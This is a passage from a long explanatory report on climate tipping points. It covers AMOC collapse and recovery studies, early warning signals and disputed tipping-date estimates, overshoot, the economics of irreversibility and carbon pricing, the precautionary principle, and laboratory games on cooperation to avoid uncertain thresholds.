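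In *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026) addressed the complaint that models ignore melting ice by adding a high but plausible flow of Greenland meltwater to a high-emissions scenario. By the end of the 23rd century the AMOC had weakened to about 3.5 Sv, versus 7.5 Sv without the meltwater, but the change was never abrupt. When they returned carbon dioxide to its 2015 level over 170 years, the circulation recovered in both cases, about 25 years later on average in the meltwater case. They stopped the meltwater before reducing carbon dioxide, which made recovery easier, but Guo and colleagues found a recovery with Greenland still melting. In an earlier comparison of eight models without Greenland melt, the AMOC recovered fully in seven.

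These results are reassuring but limited. Both teams used versions of the same climate model, EC-Earth3, so if that model is too stable, both results are wrong. Neither team ran its experiments long enough to rule out hysteresis over thousands of years. The 4,400-year simulation that did produce a hysteresis loop was driven by added fresh water, and Greenland now supplies only about 0.01 Sv, a small fraction of the amount used in such experiments. A collapse that people cannot reverse remains possible, but the case that warming could cause one is weaker than the case that large amounts of fresh water could.

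### Warning signs before a threshold

If nobody can calculate where a threshold lies, the system's behaviour might still give some warning. As a system nears a tipping point, the forces that restore it after a disturbance get weaker and it recovers more slowly, as *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) explains. Scientists call this critical slowing down. The equation at the start of this section shows how it works:

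| Driver p | Resting state x | Time for a small disturbance to shrink by 63% | Variance, relative to p = 0 | Correlation between readings half a time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 5.2 | 10.5 | 0.91 |

Under constant small random shocks, slower recovery changes the measurements in two ways. The effects of the shocks accumulate, so the variance (the spread of the readings) increases. Each reading also becomes more like the one before it, so the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive readings) increases. Most of the change comes very late. When p has covered 78% of the distance to the threshold, the variance has only a little more than doubled.

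Detecting early warning signals takes long records. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Scientists have measured the circulation (AMOC) directly and continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites a calculation that it would take 29 to 67 years of those measurements just to detect a decline.

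Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate when the collapse would happen. They used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland, recorded since 1870, as a proxy for the current's strength, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of the resulting record had both been above their normal range since about 1970. They then assumed that the system obeys the saddle-node equation and that its driver has moved towards the threshold at a steady pace since 1924. Extrapolating that trend gave a tipping date of 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

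These are corrected figures. When the paper came out, Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported a range of 2025 to 2095, and an April preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had given 2034 to 2128. The two researchers later found two coding errors, which they reported in a 2024 data archive, *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, and the journal published their *Author Correction* (2025). The choice of how many times to subtract the global average matters more than those errors did. Subtracting it once instead of twice moved the date from 2065 to 2123, a large difference for one adjustment. They subtracted it twice because that best matched a more direct estimate of the current.

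Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on artificial data from a system that could not tip. The method always predicted a tipping date, because it assumes that a tipping point lies ahead. When they applied it to the AMOC using other temperature records and other stand-ins for the current, the predicted dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond 4700. In some versions, almost a quarter of the estimates were infinite, meaning no tipping.

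One problem is that few ships took measurements in the 19th century, and the dataset the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps with values close to average. This makes the early ocean look less variable than it was, so variance seems to rise as measurements improve. None of the other datasets showed variance rising over the whole period. The assumption that the driver changes steadily is also doubtful. Carbon dioxide's warming influence has grown steadily since 1850, but it would continue to do so only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

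Ben-Yami and colleagues used several proxies for the AMOC and allowed for errors in the data, and they still found significant evidence that the current has become less stable. But they objected to using that finding to predict a tipping date. Morr and eight co-authors (2026) again disputed the Ditlevsens' dates in a direct reply.

Other recent studies disagree about the present state of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) examined how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary and concluded that the AMOC was on its way to tipping. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic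 Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that the AMOC has not weakened in the historical period.

Computer models allow a cleaner test of the signals, because researchers know when the simulated collapse comes. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) tested the standard indicators on 50,000 simulated series that tipped and 50,000 that did not. The indicators could not tell the two groups apart 200 years before tipping. Herrera-Marín points out in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) that variance and autocorrelation fell before another well-known simulated collapse, instead of rising. Herrera-Marín's own indicator gave an alarm 77 years before that collapse, compared with 29 years for the freshwater indicator. In further simulations, Herrera-Marín's indicator warned of all four collapses caused by steady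 forcing but missed all three caused by random fluctuations.

Even a correct warning signal cannot show whether the system will tip, because, as *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) notes, it cannot take account of future emissions. It also does not show what state the system would end up in. Lohmann describes AMOC models in which only part of the circulation stops, and ice-sheet simulations in which Greenland has four stable states, including one with only the northern ice left and one with only the southern. No human-caused collapse has ever happened, so nobody can check the methods against a real case.

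A warning signal is a reason to raise the estimated chance that a threshold is near, but waiting for one before acting is unwise. With the values the Ditlevsens fitted, a rise in variance becomes detectable roughly 60 years before the threshold and stops being useful roughly 20 years before it, when random fluctuations could tip the system at any time. If cutting emissions to zero takes 30 years, a government that waited for a clear signal would have to start soon after it appeared.

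### Overshoot and return

The equation shows how a system can survive an overshoot. When p is slightly above 0.385, the right-hand side is close to zero around x = −0.58, so the system moves very slowly at first. If p falls back in time, x slides back to the lower state. Let D be the furthest that p goes above the threshold and W the time it spends there. For a small overshoot with a smooth peak, the system recovers if

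D × W² < 2.3 (approximately)

A system can exceed a tipping point threshold for a limited time without tipping, and a smaller overshoot is safe for longer. An overshoot of 0.1 is safe for about 4.8 units of time, and one of 0.025 for about 9.6, so cutting the overshoot to a quarter doubles the time available. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber derived this inverse-square law in 2019, and Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues applied it to the climate in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (2021). Slow systems such as ice sheets can tolerate a much longer overshoot than fast ones such as the Amazon forest.

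Some AMOC simulations show a long delay of this kind. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites work in which the circulation collapsed up to 1,300 years after the driver passed its critical value. People might have much of that time to bring the driver back down. Random fluctuations can raise or lower the risk of collapse. *Quantifying risk of a noise-induced AMOC collapse* (2024) includes a case where they lowered it during a temporary overshoot.

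The inverse-square law is reassuring only if temperatures come back down soon enough. Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues (2023) simulated the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon as a linked system in which one can help tip another. Temporary overshoots raised the risk of tipping by up to 72% compared with paths that reached the same final temperature without overshooting. Möller, Högner and colleagues (2024) estimated that following the policies then in place for the rest of this century would carry a 45% risk of tipping at least one of the four by 2300, even if warming later returned below 1.5°C. The risk rose with every extra 0.1°C of peak warming, and much faster above 2°C. Both studies' estimates are uncertain because the thresholds they start from have wide ranges, and Möller and colleagues give a range of 23% to 71% for theirs.

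The points of no return that Aengenheyster and colleagues calculated are dates for missing a temperature target, not for losing an ice sheet or an ocean current. Even if the date for 1.5°C is missed, it may still be possible to limit how far and how long warming overshoots 1.5°C, which are the two quantities that matter in the inverse-square law.

By 2026, warming was expected to overshoot 1.5°C. Global Tipping Points projected in 2025 that this would happen within a few years, and called for halving emissions by 2030, reaching net zero by 2050 and then removing greenhouse gases from the air. In September 2026, a United Nations Environment Programme report warned that "there are no good outcomes" if warming stays above 1.5°C (Berwyn, 2026, *Climate ‘Overshoot’ Is Coming*). A month later, a review by more than 70 scientists, summarised in ESA Climate Office's *2026 climate science headlines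 outlined in new report*, found that past emissions have made some sea-level rise irreversible for centuries, but its eventual size still depends strongly on how fast emissions fall.

### Climate change as an existential risk

An irreversible change can be terrible without being existential. Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect an AMOC collapse to cool the North Atlantic region by 4 to 10°C and shift monsoons. According to Global Tipping Points, it would also severely damage food and water supplies worldwide. The loss of the ice sheets would displace hundreds of millions of people over many generations.

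Runaway warming, in which each tipping point sets off the next, is one way climate change might become an existential risk. The estimates from 2022 give little support for it. Collapse of the northern permafrost would add about 0.2 to 0.4°C, death of the whole Amazon forest up to 0.2°C, and loss of the Greenland ice about 0.13°C. An AMOC collapse would cool the planet by about 0.5°C. These amounts matter for staying below 2°C, but they are too small to turn 3°C of warming into 10°C.

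In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. He found no clear way for warming to cause one directly. Even with 20°C of warming, he argued, many coastal and high areas would never become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. Most of his estimate therefore reflects things scientists may have overlooked. In a 2022 report on climate change and the distant future, John Halstead put the risk lower still, at around 1 in 100,000.

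Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) thought such confidence was premature. In *Climate Endgame*, they called the possibility of societal collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic" and proposed a research programme on it. They pointed to simulations in which low clouds over the oceans break up at very high carbon dioxide levels, adding about 8°C of warming. They also worried about indirect harm, in which famine, extreme weather, disease and war worsen one another and overwhelm societies already in difficulty.

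The cloud result would be very important if correct, but Armstrong McKay and colleagues listed cloud break-up only as an uncertain candidate because the evidence was limited. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* that research already relies too much on implausibly high emissions scenarios, and that overstating catastrophic risks also does harm. Kemp and colleagues answered that a risk can be unlikely and still deserve study. Neither side gave a probability that could settle the disagreement. Their positions are closer than they sound, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing humanity's whole future would justify a good deal of research.

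Ord also thinks climate change could raise other risks, for example by making war between great powers more likely. This indirect route is the most plausible link between climate change and existential catastrophe. It has no known threshold, so nobody can name a date after which cutting emissions stops helping.

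## Whether irreversibility favours acting early or waiting

Since nobody knows where most climate thresholds lie, a government might wait for better science before it commits to an expensive policy. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s and have found that irreversibility can favour either acting early or waiting, depending on which has more consequences that cannot be undone.

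### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a tract of wilderness when development is permanent and the value of leaving the land wild will become clearer with time. They showed that the prospect of learning is a reason to delay development, even for someone who does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached the same result that year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

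Suppose developing the land yields 8 now and 10 later. Left wild, it yields nothing now, and later it will turn out to be worth 40 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. An owner who waits can still develop later, but gets only the 10.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 8 + 10 | 18 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.3 × 40 | 12 |
| Wait, and learn what the wilderness is worth | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 | 19 |

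Developing at once is worth 18. Waiting is worth 12 if the owner will learn nothing and 19 if the owner will learn the land's worth in time, so the owner should wait only in the second case. The quasi-option value is what learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 19 − 12 = 7. It comes entirely from the 70% of cases in which the wilderness proves worthless, because an owner who knows this can develop and collect 10, and 0.7 × 10 = 7.

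Arrow and Fisher subtracted the extra value from the benefits of development. Subtracting 7 from 18 leaves 11, which is less than the 12 that an ordinary calculation gives for preservation, so the ordinary calculation now correctly favours preservation.

Economists also use "option value" for the overall gain from waiting, which is only 1 here (19 − 18). Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning to someone who preserves the land, and the option value of investment theory as the net value of preserving the land when learning is possible.

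The result depends on whether the news arrives in time. If it does so with probability λ, waiting is worth 12 + 7λ, which exceeds 18 only when λ is above about 86%. For an owner who is sure to learn in time, waiting is best if the chance that the wilderness is worth 40 is above about 27%, compared with 45% for an owner who will learn nothing.

In the wilderness case, waiting means not taking the irreversible step of developing the land. Emitting carbon dioxide is also hard to undo, so a government that postpones climate policy is like the developer, and the closest climate equivalent of leaving the land wild is to cut emissions now.

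### Money that nobody can get back

Spending on protection can also be irreversible. OECD guidance mentions fishing fleets as a common example of equipment that owners cannot easily convert to another use. Economists call spending on such equipment a sunk cost.

Suppose a coastal city can build a flood barrier for 10, now or later. There is a 0.4 probability that the sea will later do 30 of damage; otherwise it will do none. The barrier would prevent that damage whether the city builds it now or later, but building now would also prevent 2 of flooding in the meantime. Compared with never building, building now is worth 0.4 × 30 + 2 − 10 = 4, so it passes an ordinary cost–benefit test. Waiting to learn how the sea will behave is worth 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8. The city should wait, because there is a 0.6 probability that it will not need the barrier and will save the 10.

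Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied how people who expect to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent, but also to spend less on pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. In a related three-period model from 1992, Kolstad found that if control involves no sunk cost and the pollutant never decays, faster learning justifies lower initial emissions. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can justify either higher or lower initial emissions.

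*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that the 1974 result does not settle the matter in favour of early cuts, although many policy advisers had assumed it did. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein had worked out the conditions under which the result carries over to more general problems, and even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet them. When Ulph and Ulph added learning to an existing model of warming, the prospect of better information meant that cuts today should be smaller for most of the values they tried.

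This is surprising, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. But people can choose any quantity of emissions, whereas the choice about the wilderness is all or nothing. If they learn that the damage is worse than expected, they can make up for past emissions by emitting less than they had planned. Irreversibility matters only if what they learn is so bad that they would want to emit less than zero. This reasoning assumes the damage depends smoothly on the total amount of carbon dioxide. If the extra emissions have already pushed an ice sheet past its threshold, later cuts may not make up for them.

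Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, worked out how long a government should wait. In the basic model, the government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions of a pollutant for good. It knows what damage each ton in the environment does this year, but that figure drifts at random. The government should act once the yearly damage per ton reaches

D* = k × r × (r + δ) × γ/(γ − 1)

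where k is the cost of permanently cutting emissions by one ton a year, r is the discount rate, and δ is the share of the pollutant that decays each year. The last factor is the premium for uncertainty. It depends on σ, the volatility of the damage, through γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

In Pindyck's example, k is $6,667, r is 4% and δ is 2%, so the formula without the last factor gives $16. With σ at 20%, γ is 2, which doubles the trigger to $32. If the damage is now $20, acting costs $2 billion and brings $2.5 billion in benefits, a gain of $0.5 billion. But the right to act later is worth more, at $0.78 billion, so the government should wait. Doubling σ to 40% raises the trigger to about $60.

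If the pollutant never decays, the formula gives a trigger of about $21 instead of $32, so permanent damage favours earlier action. But greater uncertainty always means more delay in this model. Pindyck's explanation is that adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. He grants that treating the entire cost as sunk may be extreme.

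Delay also creates sunk costs, because a country that postpones its climate policy keeps building power stations and roads. Hansen's argument about a decade of construction rested on how long these last. Pindyck's model includes neither the sunk costs of delay nor a threshold that a short period of emissions might cross.

In the flood barrier example, the city should build now if waiting makes more than a third of the later damage unavoidable, or if it could recover more than about two thirds of its money on finding the barrier unnecessary. The case for early action is therefore strongest when delay does lasting harm and the protective measure keeps some value even if it proves unnecessary. Waiting is easiest to justify when the measure is expensive and has no other use, and the city will soon learn whether it is needed.

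### What tipping points do to carbon prices

Economists usually express the benefit of cutting emissions as the social cost of carbon, which is the value of the harm one more ton of carbon dioxide does. It is also the carbon tax they would recommend if all other policies were ideal. Several teams have asked how much tipping points add to this cost.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, put an unknown temperature threshold into DICE, a widely used model of the economy and climate by the economist William Nordhaus. In an earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and 4.27°C. If warming rises from T to T′ in a year, the chance of crossing it is

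(T′ − T)/(4.27 − T)

The chance of crossing the tipping point is 3% for a rise from 1.0 to 1.1°C and 8% for a rise from 3.0 to 3.1°C, because each rise that doesn't cross it leaves a smaller range of temperatures where it could lie.

In this model, an extra ton of emissions raises the chance of crossing the threshold and may also do more harm once it is crossed. In one set of runs, crossing makes the climate up to twice as sensitive to carbon dioxide. In the worst of these cases, the best carbon tax for 2015 rises from about $10 a ton to $13.50, and peak warming under the best policy falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C. In another set, crossing slows the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by up to 75%. The worst case there raises the best tax to $14 and lowers peak warming to 3.0°C.

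Limiting peak warming to 2.8°C still leaves a high chance of tipping. The model starts from about 0.7°C in 2005, so by its formula the chance of crossing the threshold is nearly 60% on the way to 2.8°C, compared with 73% on the way to 3.3°C. The planner treats tipping as one cost among others and, unlike the planner in Liski and Salanié's model, notices at once when the threshold has been crossed.

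Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, reached a much higher carbon price. They added five tipping points to DICE, each of which can make the others more or less likely: the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon, and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions. They took the probabilities from a survey of experts. In the model, each event permanently lowers world output by 5–15%, and all five together lower it by 38%. They call these damages the most debatable part of the model, because scientists and economists have made few estimates of them.

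The social cost of carbon rose from $15 to $116 a ton. The best policy cut emissions by 56% at once and ended them by 2050, which held warming to about 1.4°C. It also lowered the chance of any tipping event by 2100 from 46% to 11%. In a University of Exeter (2016) press release, Lenton concluded that the world needed "to act urgently and globally".

Much of the increase comes from the planner's preferences. DICE uses a single number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Cai and colleagues separated the two and chose values they thought fitted financial data better. That change alone raised the price from $15 to $36, and the tipping points then raised it to $116. With the original DICE preferences, the same five tipping points raised it only to $28.

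In the model, crossing a threshold usually lowers the carbon price, since nobody can prevent that event any more. But the loss of the Greenland ice sheet raises the price sharply, because it makes the collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely. In the run where the Atlantic circulation collapsed first, the price was lower than in the other runs but stayed above $110.

In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) found 52 papers that modelled the economics of at least one tipping point, and rebuilt the more realistic treatments in a single model that estimates damages for each country. In that model, eight tipping points together raised the expected social cost of carbon by about a quarter.

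| Model | Without tipping points | With tipping points | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger, strongest cases | $10 | $13.50–14 | 35–40% |
| Cai and colleagues, DICE preferences | $15 | $28 | About 90% |
| Cai and colleagues, revised preferences | $36 | $116 | About 220% |
| Dietz and colleagues, main case | $52 | $65 | 24.5% |

The prices refer to different years and use dollars of different years, so the last column is the fairest comparison.

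In the main case of Dietz and colleagues, more than half of the increase in the social cost of carbon came from methane escaping from frozen deposits under the sea, and another third from thawing permafrost. The methane estimate is weak, and the total increase from all eight tipping points ranges from 4% to 49% depending on how much gas escapes. A slowdown of the Atlantic circulation lowered the social cost of carbon slightly because it spares some countries damaging heat, but the model leaves out the slowdown's effects on rainfall and marine life. Dieback of the Amazon added only 0.1%, since the model counts only the carbon that the dying forest releases.

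They think 24.5% is probably an underestimate. When they varied all the uncertain assumptions together, the average increase was 43%, and in about a tenth of the runs tipping points at least doubled the social cost of carbon. If warming slows economic growth year after year, instead of lowering the level of income, the social cost of carbon reaches thousands of dollars and tipping points add 87% to it.

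They also found that tipping points reduced consumption per person by about 1% at 3°C of warming and 1.4% at 6°C. Keen, Lenton and colleagues replied in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled* that such numbers "do not make sense". The Earth was last 6°C warmer in the Eocene, about 40 million years ago. Lenton had earlier helped to produce the $116 estimate.

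The 1.4% is less absurd than it sounds, because it is only what tipping points add to the ordinary damage from warming. Keen and colleagues also offered another way to estimate harm that markets do not price, such as damage to ecosystems. The four economists replied that this method seemed to treat all American environmental controls of the 1990s as climate policy. They had left such harm out of most of their analysis because it is notoriously hard to estimate. Including it raised the effect of tipping points only from 24.5% to 26.9%.

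The critics are right about high temperatures, because the model's damage estimates draw on how economies have responded to the temperatures of recent decades, and nobody has observed an economy at 6°C of warming. The results are more useful for the warming governments now expect, but even there they omit much of what people fear from tipping points.

All these models produce a price for each ton of emissions rather than a date after which cutting emissions is pointless. That matters as much to the argument about urgency as the size of the price. Tipping points make every year of delay more expensive, by between a quarter and a factor of three.

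### The precautionary principle

When probabilities and damages are this uncertain, some people prefer a rule to a calculation. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is the best-known form of the precautionary principle.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) used ordinary economics to examine when the prospect of scientific progress should lead people to start prevention earlier. Under a common model of preferences, it should do so only if relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much people dislike risk, is below 1. DICE uses 1.45, and Dietz and colleagues use 1.5 in their main case. With those values, expecting better science is a reason for less prevention now.

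Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defended the older result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argued that early prevention may still be right when the condition fails, and that true exceptions are rare. But *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) identifies an important exception when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. This unwillingness is one of the preferences that Cai and colleagues changed, with a large effect on their carbon price.

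The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a limited version of the principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Sunstein rejected the strong version, under which a possible harm is enough to justify regulation, because regulation creates risks of its own. The limited version is close to quasi-option value. Under it, people should be willing to pay something to keep their options open when a loss would be irreversible and they expect to learn more. The amount depends on the size of the loss and on what the precaution itself would commit them to. This version supports preservation in the wilderness example and waiting in the flood barrier example.

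The philosopher Neil Manson explained in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) why stronger versions of the principle go wrong. Each version states what kind of damage matters, how much evidence of it people need, and what they should then do. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough evidence, the principle can forbid opposite actions. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might disrupt the monsoons, but not spraying might let an ice sheet collapse. A rule against anything that might cause irreversible disaster forbids both.

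Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, tried to defend the principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when it applies. Gardiner borrowed John Rawls's idea of maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner argued that this is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. The threats must also be realistic, not merely imagined.

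These conditions answer Manson's objection when the danger on one side is far-fetched. They help much less with the reflective particles, where both dangers are realistic and neither option guarantees an acceptable outcome. Climate policy as a whole meets them only in part. Some of its worst outcomes are unacceptable and have no reliable probabilities, but people in poor countries care a great deal about the growth they might lose under very strict emission limits. The principle is most persuasive for precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse, which are also the ones that would be justified by an ordinary calculation of option value.

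## Experiments on cooperation to avoid a shared threshold

The economic models above have a single planner who decides for everyone. But nearly 200 governments set climate policy, and each would gain by free-riding, which means letting the others cut emissions while it carries on as before. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett asked whether fear of crossing a shared threshold could prevent free-riding. The answer depends on how well governments know where the threshold is.

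### Why a known threshold helps

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg later built a game that illustrates the theory. Ten players each get €11 to spend on poker chips, which stand for emission cuts. A player can buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each chip bought pays every player €0.05, which represents the benefit of slowing gradual climate change.

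Without a threshold, a player who buys a cheap chip pays €0.10 and gets back €0.05, while the group as a whole receives €0.50. The game is then a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by buying no cheap chips, even though everyone would be better off if all the players bought theirs.

The next version of the game adds a catastrophe, in which every player loses €15 if the group buys fewer than 150 chips. If nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth ends with €12.50 by also buying 15, at a cost of €6, but with only €2.75 by buying none, because the group then misses the threshold. Each player therefore does best to contribute as long as the others do, which makes this a coordination problem. The group could still get stuck with nobody buying chips, because no player can buy 150 alone, but players who can talk to each other should be able to avoid that. Barrett thought treaties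 were very well suited to this kind of coordination.

Countries that know where a threshold is may still cross it if the loss from crossing is too small compared with the cost of preventing it. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries would be better off collectively if they avoided a catastrophe that costs each of them at least 50 units. But each country has a reason to do its share only if its loss would be above about 420. If the loss is between those figures, the countries cross the threshold even though they know exactly where it is.

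If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. The buyer also gets the usual €0.05, for a total of €0.20, far less than the €1 an expensive chip costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the ten players should buy all 200 chips, but no selfish player would buy an expensive one.

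Uncertainty about the threshold makes the risk of disaster rise gradually instead of all at once, as uncertainty about the date did in the earlier model of delay. Here it also weakens the incentive to cooperate. A player who defects no longer makes disaster certain for everyone, including themselves. They add a small risk that all ten players share, and they keep the whole saving. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't weaken the incentive in this way, because the average loss from missing a known threshold is still very large.

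Barrett saw the same structure in space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing. This structure would also matter for an AI treaty if nobody knew which level of capability was dangerous.

### Testing the theory

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the first well-known game of this kind in 2008. Groups of six students played ten rounds, starting with €40 each. In every round, each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost their contributions and had a 90% chance of losing the rest as well. Giving €2 a round would have left everyone with €20, compared with an expected €4 if nobody gave anything, but only five of the ten groups reached the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that contributions were higher when the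 risk of loss was high, but that many groups still narrowly missed the target.

Barrett thought these groups failed mainly because the players could not communicate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports supporting evidence from a game in which communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on committed free-riders.

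Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, using the poker-chip game. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal amount, and everyone saw the results. Neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change, and an extra €20 made sure that nobody went home in debt. Ten groups played each version:

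| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss (€10–20) | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Location of the threshold (100–200) | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players bought less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when nothing was uncertain. Players facing an uncertain threshold also proposed higher group totals than those who knew it, apparently to encourage others to give. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of escape, and the best of those still faced an 80% risk.

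### How much uncertainty is too much

The theory predicts a sharp dividing line. Let X be the loss, c the price of an expensive chip and b the benefit of a chip to its buyer. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width R, one more chip reduces the expected loss by X/R. Buying it pays if

X/R + b ≥ c, or R ≤ X/(c − b)

With the values in the game, the limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Players should therefore cooperate if the range is 10 chips wide and give up if it is 20 wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tried three new ranges and compared them with two sets of results from 2012:

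| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Average chips bought | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the deciding chip | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

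The other six groups in the 145–155 version had a 30–80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the range was widened to 140–160, no group had any chance. The best group bought 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold, and the average group bought far fewer.

The theory correctly predicts where cooperation breaks down but underestimates how much players contribute beyond that point. It predicts that selfish players beyond the dividing line will buy no chips, yet these players bought between 77 and 117 on average. Many bought only their ten cheap chips.

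Groups also contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared the game with a version that had no catastrophe. Groups bought an average of 49 chips without a threshold, 77 with an uncertain one (over 50% more) and 151 with a known one. The last two averages match the 2012 results, so the new evidence is the figure of 49.

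The value of the extra effort depends on what it achieves if the group still crosses the threshold. In the game, 28 extra chips bring each player €1.40, a small sum compared with a loss of €15. Outside the laboratory, emission cuts too small to avoid the threshold still prevent some damage, so the extra effort could be worth considerably more.

### When nobody knows the date

These games have a hidden target but a fixed deadline. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) disclosed the target and made the deadline uncertain for some groups. They told 41 groups of six that the target was 120 units. Each player started with 40, and if the group fell short, there was a 90% risk that its players would lose what they had left. Twelve groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For another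 14, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after round 8 and after each later round. For the last 15, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after round 6 and after each later round. All the groups knew that the average length was ten rounds.

Players who did not know the end date gave earlier, as someone who calls for urgent action would hope, and the greater the uncertainty, the more they gave in the first five rounds. But their groups did not reach the target more often. About two thirds of the groups with a fixed end date reached it. Groups with the smaller uncertainty did about as well, and those with the larger uncertainty did worse.

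To be safe by round 6, a group had to give an average of 20 units a round, out of a possible 24. That is the same total as 12 a round for ten rounds, but anyone who gave generously at the start had to trust the others to do the same, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues did not let the players communicate. In successful groups in the two uncertain versions, players tended to give more after a generous round and less after a stingy one. Contributions also became more unequal, with some people giving well over their share to make up for the rest.

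People can thus start sooner when they are uncertain about a date, but they do less when they don't know how much effort is required. Climate policy involves both kinds of uncertainty, and none of these experiments combined them, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

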